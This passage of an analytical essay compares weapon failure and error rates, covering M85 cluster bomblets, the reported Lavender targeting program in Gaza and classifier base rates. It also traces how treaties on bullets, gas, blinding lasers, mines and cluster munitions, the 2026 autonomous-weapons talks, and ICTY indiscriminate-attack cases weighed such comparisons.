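The sample was not random, as King and colleagues acknowledge. Clearance teams knew about these sites because people had found unexploded bomblets there, so sites with no duds were left out. But this bias can't explain the gap. If 1% of bomblets failed, a shell that left any duds would leave 1.3 on average, and the shells in Lebanon left about five each. The study shows that the advertised rate was far too low for the places examined, though it covers too few sites to establish an exact rate for the whole war.

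The design of the bomblet explains much of the gap. As an M85 falls, its spin and a trailing ribbon arm the fuse, which also lights a short delay charge. The bomblet should explode when it lands, and if it doesn't, the delay charge should set it off a few seconds later. But this backup works only if the bomblet has armed, and the backup and the main fuse share a detonator. If a bomblet gets bent as it leaves the shell, or has a faulty detonator, both the main fuse and the backup can therefore fail.

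The tests provided little evidence about the backup self-destruct mechanism because hard gravel is ideal for setting off the main fuse. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets needed the mechanism, and it failed in nine of those. Without it, the Norwegian dud rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. On soft ground or among bushes, many more bomblets would have depended on it. Conditions could have been harder in Lebanon, where the ground was mostly firm and the Israeli crews were professionals firing from home territory.

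The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. King and colleagues left out shells that failed to open properly because they were testing the bomblet's reliability. That is a sensible way to judge a fuse, but a dud is equally dangerous to a villager whichever part of the weapon failed. Some sources gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which leaves out duds considered safe because they had not armed. The investigators reject that distinction because rough handling can arm such a bomblet and set it off.

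Even so, the M85 did better than the weapons it was meant to replace. The United Nations-backed mine action centre in southern Lebanon thought 25% a realistic dud rate for all the bomblets used there, most of them older American types. According to Human Rights Watch, one of these types, the M77, had failed 5% to 23% of the time even in tests. A government that accepted the M85 because it was an improvement would have been right about that, but the weapon's dud rate in the field was about ten times the claimed 1%.

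A low failure rate can also leave a large number of duds. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) calculates that if only 1% of the bomblets fired into southern Lebanon had failed, there would still have been about 40,000 duds. It also compares two versions of an American missile, one with a single warhead and one carrying 950 bomblets. At a 10% failure rate, 500 missiles of the first version would leave 50 duds, and 500 of the second would leave 47,500.

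The same issue came up in 2023, when the United States, which has not joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, sent cluster shells to Ukraine. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's top policy official, said the shells had a dud rate of no more than 2.35%, while Russia was using cluster munitions with rates of 30% to 40%. The American figure came from the Pentagon's own tests and the Russian one was an estimate of performance in war, so the figures reflect different conditions as well as different weapons. The American shells also carried the same basic types of bomblets that had failed so often in Lebanon. The shells may still have been more reliable than the Russian munitions, but a fair comparison would need dud counts from similar ground in Ukraine.

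### A target list said to be 90 per cent accurate

The best-known error rate for AI in targeting comes from Gaza. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, describes a program that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers reportedly used the scores to choose whom to bomb. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't fire anything.

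According to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then allowed officers to adopt the program's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. At its peak, Lavender flagged 37,000 people. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of them were not members of Hamas's military wing.

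The sample size is a minor problem, because with 300 people, chance alone would make the 90% uncertain by only three or four percentage points either way. The checkers' definition of a correct result is a bigger problem. "Affiliated with Hamas" could include people who were not fighters, and one source said that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct identification.

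The 90% also applies only to the minimum score for getting onto the list when the sample was checked. One officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to flag police and civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold normally raises the share of mistakes, so the original sample doesn't show how accurate the names added later were.

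Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or the technology behind it, learns from a set of known militants and a much larger set of unlabelled people. The program looks for people who resemble the militants. Its mistakes are hard to measure because an unlabelled person may be a civilian or an unknown militant. Human Rights Watch also warns that phones don't reliably show who someone is or where they are, particularly when people flee, lose their phones or share them.

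The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a response to The Guardian. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify every target. The officers, however, said that for junior militants they often spent about 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, notes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems. The 10% error rate is an allegation by several insiders about an internal check that nobody has published.

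Even if the figure is right, it lacks a baseline. One officer trusted the statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", which is close to Arkin's argument about anger. But neither the officers nor the army gave an error rate for the older method, in which analysts built a case against each person by hand. That method also produced far fewer targets, so even if it was wrong more often, it may have led to fewer mistakes in total.

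The error rate also excludes bystanders. Suppose an army bombs 100 people on such a list at home, and each strike also kills three relatives or neighbours. Ten of the targets are civilians, but the strikes kill 310 civilians in all. According to two of +972 Magazine's sources, the army was at one stage willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under such a policy, most of the dead could be civilians even if the list had no mistakes.

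The Guardian reported in August 2025 that an Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths in the war. On those figures, about 83% of the dead would be civilians. The army disputed the figures, and the count would miss any fighters not named in the database. The 83% figure also covers every kind of attack, so it can't show how many people died because of AI.

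### What is known about autonomous drones

The record of weapons that select their own targets comes mostly from places without civilians. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, often from fixed positions and with a person watching who can intervene. A ship's gun that has shot down incoming missiles for decades without hitting a civilian may be very reliable at recognising missiles, but it has rarely been used where it could mistake a farmer for a soldier.

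Drones in Ukraine operate much closer to people, but the published figures mostly concern whether they reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%, mainly because a drone that steers itself through the last stretch no longer needs a radio link that the enemy can jam. Fewer misses could spare people nearby, but a person had already picked the target in most of these attacks, so the figure doesn't measure how well a drone would choose between a soldier and a civilian.

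Crash rates per mile are available for driverless cars, but there is no comparable public data for autonomous drones. To produce it, an army would have to record every activation, including those that ended without a strike, and then find out who had been hit. Identifying those people is the hardest step, because the people best placed to investigate are often on the other side of the front line. If the army assumes that everyone its drones killed was a fighter, its records will show no civilian deaths even if there were some.

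### Why test accuracy does not carry over to war

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, such as fighters and civilians. Its developers usually measure its accuracy on examples whose true category they already know. The same classifier can be much less accurate in war because conditions there differ from those of the test.

Conditions change, as they did when the M85 was used outside the gravel range. A classifier trained on people's habits before a war will be applied to people who have fled their homes and swapped phones. Frequently changing phones or addresses was reportedly one of the signs that could raise a person's score, and civilians do both in a war. Old data causes similar problems. Human Rights Watch found that Israeli military data for monitoring evacuations contained population figures consistent with a census taken ten years earlier.

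Test results also don't show how a classifier performs once the enemy adapts to it. Fighters who learn that a phone can get them killed will leave it behind or give it to someone else. An officer told +972 Magazine that a Hamas member might pass a phone to a son or an older brother, and that the army would then bomb the new owner at home. In such a case, giving the phone away both hides the fighter from the classifier and makes the new owner a false target.

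Even if nothing changed and nobody hid, a classifier could fail because fighters are rare. Suppose a town has 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 are fighters, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. It flags 950 fighters, but it also flags 5% of the 99,000 civilians, which is 4,950 people. Of the 5,900 people it flags, 84% are civilians.

The general formula, for a classifier that is right about a fraction a of both groups in a population where a fraction p are fighters, is:

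share of flagged people who are fighters = ap / (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p))

With a fixed at 95%, the result depends entirely on how common fighters are.

| Fighters in the population | Flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A developer who tests the classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians will get the results in the first row, while an army that uses it on the whole town will get those in the fourth, even though the classifier is 95% accurate in both cases.

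The figure reported for Lavender is instead the share of flagged people whom the checkers judged to be Hamas members, so it already reflects how common such people were. To reach 90% on that measure in the imaginary town while still finding 95% of the fighters, a classifier could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 940, far fewer than the one in 20 that a 95% accuracy rate allows.

Checking the flagged people helps only if the check adds new information. If all the fighters are men and half the civilians are women, confirming that each flagged person is a man removes about 2,475 civilians. The list then contains 950 fighters and 2,475 civilian men, so 72% of the people on it are still civilians. Applying a second classifier with the same accuracy to the original list would reduce the civilian share to about 21%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two classifiers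 that use data from the same phone will tend to make the same mistakes.

An attacker who followed the classifier would still do better than one who picked adults in the town at random, hitting a civilian 84 times out of 100 instead of 99. A defender of the classifier could therefore correctly say that it distinguishes fighters from civilians better than shelling does, even though most of the people it picks out are civilians.

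## When weapon bans accepted or refused the comparison

Governments still have to decide whether to allow a new weapon even if it clearly does less harm than the old ones. Since the nineteenth century they have made this decision about bullets, gas, lasers, mines and cluster munitions, usually after somebody argued that the weapon was no worse than those already in use.

### A ban that is itself a comparison

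At St Petersburg in 1868, a group of mostly European states agreed not to use explosive bullets under 400 grams. They reasoned that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling soldiers is enough to do this, and that weapons which "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" go too far. They judged weapons against the injury needed to put a soldier out of action. An ordinary bullet already disables the soldier it hits, and a bullet that explodes inside the body does more damage to the same soldier without disabling anyone else.

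Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I forbids all weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". This rule protects soldiers, who may be attacked under the rules on distinction and proportionality. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, defined unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". Deciding what was unavoidable means asking whether a less cruel weapon would have achieved the same objective. If none would, the definition permits even terrible injuries. The court held that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law, but could not say whether it would do so when a state's survival was at stake.

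Military lawyers often use a different test, comparing a weapon's wounds with those that other weapons already cause. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a grenade scatters plastic splinters that X-rays can't find. Its wounds may be no worse than those from an ordinary shell, so it passes the lawyers' test. But hiding the splinters from surgeons does nothing to disable the soldier, so the grenade fails the court's test. A 1980 protocol bans weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays can't detect.

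When delegates at the Hague peace conference of 1899 wanted to ban bullets that expand in the body, Britain defended them by comparing them with older weapons. *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, an account by Frederick Holls, the American delegation's secretary, records the British case. In the Chitral campaign of 1895, on India's north-west frontier, the army's new small bullets had passed through men without stopping them. Britain and its Indian government then adopted expanding bullets, including the dum-dum. The British argued that these caused wounds no more severe than those from the larger bullets of earlier rifles. British troops had also been using a hollow-nosed bullet in 1868, and nobody at that year's St Petersburg conference had objected to it.

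The committee voted twenty to two for the ban, with Britain and the United States against. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, warned that banning one design would leave engineers free to invent crueller ones, such as a bullet that turned end over end in the body. He proposed banning every bullet that injured a man more than necessary to disable him, but the conference never voted on his text. Holls expected the two countries to be proved right. Britain accepted the ban in 1907, and the ICRC now lists it as customary law.

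Crozier was right about the gap, since many modern rifle bullets tumble and no treaty bans them. But his rule would have been hard to enforce, because the British sincerely believed that the dum-dum did no more damage than necessary.

### Gas, torpedoes and shells

The same conference banned projectiles whose purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, cast the only vote against the ban, although Britain would support it only if every other country did. Mahan objected that nobody had a practical gas shell yet, so delegates could not know whether it would injure people more than necessary. He said people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, but now used them without qualms. He also found it illogical to worry about gassing men when everyone accepted torpedoing a warship at midnight and leaving four or five hundred sailors "to be choked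 by water".

The torpedo comparison exposes an inconsistency, but the delegates could have removed it by banning torpedoes as well. Explosive shells were also the more natural baseline, because an army would fire gas shells at the same soldiers it would otherwise attack with explosive ones, while a navy uses torpedoes to sink ships. Mahan's complaint about missing evidence was fairer, but that evidence could come only from the use of gas in war. Germany used it in April 1915, releasing it from cylinders on the ground, which the ban on projectiles did not cover.

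The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane used casualty figures from the First World War to defend chemical weapons. His *Callinicus* (1925) reports that mustard gas caused 150,000 casualties in the British army, of whom fewer than 4,000 died (about 1 in 40) and about 700 became permanently unfit (about 1 in 200). A magazine summary from the same year, *Reconsidering Poison Gas as a Weapon*, gives his figure for shells as one death for every three casualties. Haldane had been wounded, buried alive and asphyxiated, and he thought a septic shell wound was by far the worst of these.

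Haldane's comparison is better than Mahan's, because a gun that fires a gas shell does so instead of firing an explosive one. But a death rate per casualty doesn't show how many casualties each weapon causes. If a day's gas shelling injures 20 times as many men as a day's ordinary shelling, it kills more men, even if gas kills only 1 in 40 casualties and ordinary shelling kills 1 in 3. His figures also come from soldiers, many of whom had masks, and would not apply to city residents without them. He was writing only seven years after the war, too soon to count all the cancers that mustard gas can cause.

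The early chlorine and phosgene clouds were much deadlier. Haldane estimated that they caused at least 20,000 casualties among poorly protected British troops and killed at least a quarter of them. He blamed memories of these attacks for the decision at the Washington Conference of 1921–22 to renounce gas while keeping bayonets, shells and incendiary bombs. The conference's treaty never took effect, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using poisonous gas in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possessing chemical weapons.

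The 1993 treaty even forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare, although police may use it. Haldane had called tear gas "the most humane weapon ever invented". He wrote that the Germans used it in the Argonne in 1915 to capture about 2,400 French soldiers, almost all unwounded. By his comparison, tear gas should have been the first exception to any ban.

A good reason for refusing that exception is that soldiers who see a cloud drifting towards them can't easily tell whether it is tear gas or something lethal, and may answer with lethal gas of their own. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that enemies can settle on "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" raises the question of how much. This argument for a fixed limit doesn't depend on gas being crueller than shells.

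### From shotguns to blinding lasers

American military lawyers have often relied on comparisons with other weapons. In September 1918 Germany protested that the shotguns American troops carried in the trenches caused unnecessary suffering, and threatened to execute any prisoner caught with one. The United States replied that the shotgun was lawful compared with other accepted weapons. An army lawyer likened its spread of pellets to a shrapnel shell or a burst of machine-gun fire. In 1997 W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, reviewed plans for a new combat shotgun and also found it lawful. The comparison is persuasive here because being hit by several pellets is much like being hit by several bullets.

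Parks had already used the same method to defend a far more controversial weapon. The United States' *Memorandum of Law* (1988), which he prepared, considers whether soldiers may use lasers to blind enemy troops. He argued that a weapon's effects must be judged against those of comparable weapons. Bullets, mines and shell fragments had blinded soldiers in every recent American war, and unlike lasers they also frequently killed. He therefore called a laser injury "more humane". Parks added that a ban would create a contradiction. If an army aimed a laser rangefinder at a tank, it could lawfully blind soldiers riding on the outside, but it would break the law by deliberately blinding a soldier walking ten metres away.

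The ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons* answers the question "Isn't it better to blind than to kill?" by arguing that armies would use lasers in addition to guns, so blinding would not replace killing. Attackers could not see from a distance whether a laser had worked, so they would shoot anyway, and a blinded soldier would be easier to hit. The ICRC also argued that 60% of war casualties survive and fully recover, whereas people blinded by lasers would not regain their sight. Nobody had used the weapons in battle, so the ICRC's claim about how armies would behave and the American claim that lasers would be more humane were both predictions.

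Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) describes the negotiations from inside the ICRC's legal division. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. It held one of them mainly because opponents of a ban kept saying that blindness was no worse than death or other war injuries. The experts disagreed about whether blinding lasers were already illegal, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule. Many government officials found it hard to accept any limit on the harm that weapons could do to soldiers in battle.

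In early 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose a new treaty on blinding lasers. That spring a Chinese company offered for sale a portable laser that could injure eyes, and an American rifle-mounted laser was close to production. These developments showed governments that the weapons would spread beyond a few armies. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes, and 51 members of Congress called for a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference in Vienna, the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban on lasers designed to blind permanently.

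The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they have other uses in combat. It requires precautions with other military lasers but tolerates blindness as a side effect of their legitimate use. The states therefore kept the contradiction Parks described. It is less strange than he suggested, because the law makes a similar distinction for civilians. An attacker may sometimes harm them as a side effect but may never target them. The ICRC had wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but several governments would accept only a ban on a type of laser.

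States banned blinding lasers without deciding whether Parks had applied the old law correctly. They also gave up little, since they kept the rangefinders and target designators that their armies valued most.

### Turning war wounds into a fixed limit

After the laser negotiations, doctors at the ICRC tried to make the superfluous injury rule less dependent on lawyers' choice of comparator. They called their project SIrUS, short for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". As the ICRC's *The SIrUS project* (1998) explains, they took the documented effects of ordinary weapons as a yardstick. They combined records from the ICRC's hospitals with military data and proposed that a weapon causes superfluous injury if its design foreseeably produces any of the following:

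- a specific disease, abnormal physical or psychological state, permanent disability or disfigurement
- the death of more than 25% of casualties in the field, or more than 5% of those who reach hospital
- wounds of Grade 3, the most severe class in the Red Cross system
- effects for which there is no well-recognised and proven treatment.

A blinding laser meets the first criterion and usually the fourth. Mustard gas killed about 2.5% of its casualties by Haldane's figures, which is well below both limits on deaths, but its blisters and lung damage would probably count under the first criterion.

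The shells of 1914–18 might have failed a test meant to treat ordinary shells as acceptable. The test's two limits on deaths together allow at most about 29% of casualties to die: 25% in the field and 5% of the remaining 75% in hospital. Haldane's figure is one death in three, or about 33%. Death rates depend on medical care and how quickly the wounded reach it, as well as on the weapon, so a limit taken from one set of wars may not suit another.

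McClelland, a British military lawyer, notes that the project treated the effects of a weapon's design as most important. Critics objected mainly to this, because the legal rule weighs suffering against military need, which the criteria left out. A weapon that killed 30% of its casualties would fail the criteria even if nothing else could stop an attack. They also questioned the wound classification and the data behind it. The ICRC dropped the proposal after government experts criticised it at a meeting in Switzerland in January 2001.

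The ICRC turned instead to how states review their own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, which followed the 2001 meeting, advises states on these reviews.

Someone reviewing a weapon's legality for a state must ask whether a treaty binding that state bans the weapon, whether it causes superfluous injury, and whether it is indiscriminate in its normal or expected use. Only the injury question requires a comparison. A shell that malfunctions less often than its predecessor still fails the review if such a treaty bans it. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC adds that reviewers must be able to predict how the system will behave, and must review it again if machine learning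 changes how it selects or attacks targets.

An obvious weakness of these reviews is that each state judges its own weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision, told a UN meeting in 2015 that few states complied and that the process lacked transparency and a common standard. It also warned that governments tend to treat a weapon they already have as legal if no treaty has banned it.

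### Why self-destructing mines got no exemption

Sea mines were the first victim-triggered weapons to get a treaty of their own. In 1907 states agreed that certain mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. Rules for landmines followed in 1980, and states tightened them in 1996 after complaints that they were too weak. The 1996 rules let armies scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery only if at least 90% would destroy themselves within 30 days and a backup ensured that no more than one in 1,000 still worked as a mine after 120 days.

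Those limits reflected a version of the comparative argument, because they treated a mine that switches itself off as better than one that lasts for decades. States rejected that argument in the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans every mine designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, however long it lasts. During the final talks, the United States sought an exception for self-destructing anti-personnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

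The American case for exempting self-destructing mines was strong on later casualties, if the mines worked as designed. But while such a mine is live, a child can set it off as well as a soldier, just as with an old mine. Campaigners also doubted that the mines were as reliable as advertised, and the field record of self-destructing bomblets later supported that doubt. An exception would have helped mainly rich armies and made it harder to persuade poorer ones to give up their simpler mines. The governments preferred a ban without exceptions, even though self-destructing mines were not as bad as old ones.

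Parks maintained that mine bans were meant to protect civilians. Hausman, in the trade magazine Small Arms Review, quotes him as writing that such initiatives had never suggested that mines caused enemy soldiers unnecessary suffering. The text of the Ottawa Convention contradicts him, because the states that adopted it based it partly on the rule against causing superfluous injury, according to *Rule 70. Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury*, from the ICRC's study of customary law.

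### The cluster weapons that a treaty allows

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 does contain an exception for more advanced weapons. Some governments had hoped to keep cluster shells with low failure rates, and Britain wanted to keep its M85s. The treaty instead ignores failure rates. Under Article 2(2)(c), a munition falls outside the ban only if it meets all five of these conditions:

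- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

An inspector can check most of these conditions without firing anything. A limit of 1% duds would have led to arguments about how to account for gravel and soft ground, and which failures count. The limit on the number of submunitions also caps the duds each weapon can leave behind, so a shell with nine submunitions can leave at most nine duds. Still, the conditions don't guarantee that a permitted weapon will do less harm than a banned one in a particular attack.

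The German SMArt 155 shell, which carries two submunitions that search for vehicles, meets the conditions. The American CBU-105 does not, because it carries 40 target-seeking warheads in ten canisters and each warhead weighs less than four kilograms. The United States had cited this bomb in Geneva as an example of how autonomy could spare civilians, so a weapon can be much better than its predecessors and still fail to meet a fixed requirement.

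The third condition favours a form of autonomy, since a permitted submunition has to find its own target. But the target must be an "object", which legal commentators cited by the ICRC take to mean vehicles and equipment, not people.

### Leaving the mine and cluster treaties

Both treaties allow a state to leave with six months' notice. In 2025 and 2026 several countries near Russia did so.

| State | Treaty it left | Date the withdrawal took effect |
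|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Anti-personnel mines | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Anti-personnel mines | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Anti-personnel mines | 20 February 2026 |

In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Russia has never joined either treaty and has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine. The ministers promised to keep obeying humanitarian law and protecting civilians.

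Ukraine, which is still a party to the mine treaty, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state at war can't complete a withdrawal until the conflict ends. The drafters evidently foresaw that governments would want to leave during a war, when the ban would begin to limit how they fought.

Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma around mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them again. The ICRC has long doubted the mines' military value. A study of 26 conflicts that it published in 1996 found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had decided any of them. The withdrawing governments can reply that a minefield is useful if it slows an invasion until help arrives, even if it doesn't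 win the war.

The ministers compared having mines with facing an invasion without them, rather than arguing that mines were no worse than other weapons. Their comparison depends on both how many civilians each mine harms and what an occupying army would do to civilians. It is hard to test because nobody knows whether mines would prevent an occupation. A government could also use the same reasoning to justify almost any banned weapon, including gas.

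### From mines to autonomous weapons

The ICRC uses the history of mines to argue for its proposed bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. A mine explodes when a person or vehicle sets it off, and the soldier who laid it doesn't know who or what that will be. An autonomous weapon that attacks whatever fits a target profile leaves its user similarly uncertain. States first tried restricting mines, found that inadequate, and then banned mines triggered by people while leaving anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC wants the rules for autonomous weapons to make the same distinction between people and objects.

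The comparison with mines is weaker on duration, since a drone with a 30-minute battery causes much less of the delayed harm that made mines notorious. A drone can also carry better sensors than a pressure plate. But states refused to exempt anti-personnel mines that self-destructed within hours or days, which supports the ICRC's position that a short life doesn't excuse a weapon that can't recognise civilians. Anyone defending the drone would have to show that it reliably recognises civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law also protects.

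The ICRC also points out that the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers worked well because armies had not yet fielded the weapons. That is less encouraging for autonomous weapons, because armies already use some of them, and the United States and Russia value the technology far more than anyone valued blinding lasers. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers' reluctance to give up weapons before their rivals do has held back nuclear disarmament and the elimination of mines.

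Governments discussed controls on AI weapons in Geneva in November 2026, under the same 1980 convention that produced the laser ban. Support for controls was broad. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in late October. A Peruvian ambassador had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty by 2028. Seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027.

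The decision on 21 November to "elaborate" an accord by 2028 was weaker. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that some of the convention's 128 parties had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing.

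Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition for the lack of a treaty mandate. The American opposition may not last, since the United States reversed its position on blinding lasers within months. Supporters of a ban could also negotiate one outside the convention, which requires consensus. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the 1995 conference that agreed on lasers failed to agree on mines. Two years later, governments that wanted a mine ban concluded one outside the convention, without the United States, Russia or China.

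## How courts decide that an attack was indiscriminate

Unless states agree on a treaty about autonomous weapons, a court judging an attack with one will apply the general ban on indiscriminate attacks. Judges have interpreted that ban mainly in cases about rockets, mortars and unguided bombs. The most detailed judgments come from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN Security Council set up in 1993 to try people for crimes in the Yugoslav wars.

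Prosecutors there usually charged leaders and commanders with attacking civilians, so the judges had to decide what, if anything, a defendant's forces had been aiming at. Showing that a different weapon would have killed more people doesn't help a defendant with that question.

### Cluster rockets on Zagreb

On 1 May 1995 the Croatian army attacked part of the territory that rebel Serbs held in Croatia. Milan Martić, president of the Serbs' self-declared republic, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb, the Croatian capital, on the next two days. The rocket attacks killed seven people and injured 214. At Martić's trial, the ICTY (2007) inferred largely from the properties of the rocket that he had attacked civilians.

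The M-87 Orkan is unguided. Each rocket carried 288 bomblets and released them 800 to 1,000 metres above the city. Each bomblet held 420 pellets, for a total of about 121,000 per rocket. The bomblets from one rocket covered about two hectares. Where they landed was largely a matter of chance, because the crews fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away, and at its maximum range of 50 kilometres an Orkan can miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction.

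Martić's lawyers argued that Zagreb contained military targets, including the defence ministry, the presidential palace and the airport. The judges considered this irrelevant, given the nature of the rocket. The ministry's complex measured 300 by 400 metres. If rockets aimed at it scattered evenly over a circle with a radius of 1,000 metres, only about one in 26 would open above the complex. Of the targets that the Serb army reported firing at, the rockets hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park.

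The judges concluded that the Orkan, given its characteristics and the firing range, was "incapable of hitting specific targets". They did not ask how many people ordinary shells would have killed, and their reasoning does not depend on the answer. They did consider what Martić knew. By the second day, news coverage had shown everyone involved what the rockets did to a city, and he ordered another attack anyway. The judges sentenced him to 35 years in prison for this and other crimes, and the appeal judges upheld the sentence in 2008.

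The judges also called the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon", which is broader than their reasoning supports. They accepted that armies mainly use it against soldiers and armoured vehicles. A crew that fired it at a tank column in open country might have broken no law, since no treaty banned cluster munitions at the time. *Unacceptable Risk* (2015), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, more carefully describes the Orkan as unsuitable for use in a populated area. On that reading, the Orkan resembles the Scud missile, which was unlawful to use against cities but not against troops in the desert.

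### Air bombs and mortars in Sarajevo

During the siege of Sarajevo, Bosnian Serb forces attached rocket motors to aircraft bombs and launched them at the city from the ground. Dragomir Milošević (no relation to Slobodan Milošević) commanded the corps around Sarajevo from August 1994. According to IWPR's *Sarajevo Siege General Gets 33 Years*, the trial judges called the modified air bomb "a highly inaccurate weapon with great explosive power". The judges found that his corps knew this. They also cited an April 1995 order in which Milošević told a brigade to prepare an air bomb and select the target "where the greatest casualties and material damage would be inflicted".

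The ICTY came closest to ranking weapons when its judges read out their findings in 2007. They called the air bombs "perhaps the worst feature" of a campaign that also used snipers and mortars, because the bombs were inaccurate and served no military purpose. The comparison counted against the air bombs but did not excuse the mortars. According to the ICTY, the whole campaign killed or injured more than a thousand civilians. The judges sentenced Milošević to 33 years, which the appeal judges cut to 29. IWPR's *Siege Sarajevo Conviction Upheld* reports that the appeal judges confirmed his guilt for ordering the air bomb attacks.

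The accuracy of the air bombs remained in dispute. Detektor's *Modified Air Bombs Launched by Bosnian Serb Army Were Precise* (2015) describes an argument about it at the later trial of Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb army's commander. The prosecutor said that the bombs sometimes fell as far as 250 metres from the target, while a defence expert called them precise. An error of 250 metres is not unusual for an ordinary unguided shell at long range. If the prosecutor's figure is right, the size of the error alone can't explain why judges condemned the air bomb. Some of these bombs weighed 250 kilograms, so one that landed 250 metres off target in a city could wreck a block of flats.

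Stanislav Galić commanded the same corps before Milošević, from September 1992. His forces shelled the city mainly with ordinary mortars and artillery, which are not indiscriminate by nature. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the judges inferred attacks on civilians from how his forces had used these weapons. They considered the distance to the front line, whether there was fighting nearby, whether there was a military target, whether the attackers could have seen who the victims were, and the pattern of attacks over almost two years.

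The mortar attacks that PAX lists from this case struck a football tournament, people collecting water, a car park in a residential area, and the Markale market. About 200 people were watching the football, including many off-duty soldiers. A majority of the judges held that firing into such a crowd, with numerous children in it, would clearly be indiscriminate despite the soldiers' presence. At Markale, on 5 February 1994, a single mortar shell killed more than 60 people. In his dissent, Judge Rafael Nieto-Navia was not satisfied that the prosecution had proved where that shell came from. The trial judges sentenced Galić to 20 years, and the appeal judges increased this to life.

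The judges counted the crews' skill against their commanders and did not ask whether mortars were better or worse than other weapons. At Milošević's trial, Major Eimers told the ICTY that crews on both sides could hit their targets if they had the grid references. A commander with crews that accurate will find it hard to explain why their shells keep landing on people queuing for water. It is also hard to justify firing bombs into a city when they can't hit a specific target.

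A mortar shell hit the Markale market again on 28 August 1995, during Milošević's command. It killed 34 people and wounded 78, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal. SENSE also reported that the trial judges rejected the defence's claim that someone had staged the massacre with a stationary explosive. The appeal judges later cleared Milošević of responsibility for the strike because he had been in hospital in Belgrade.

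### The 200-metre standard

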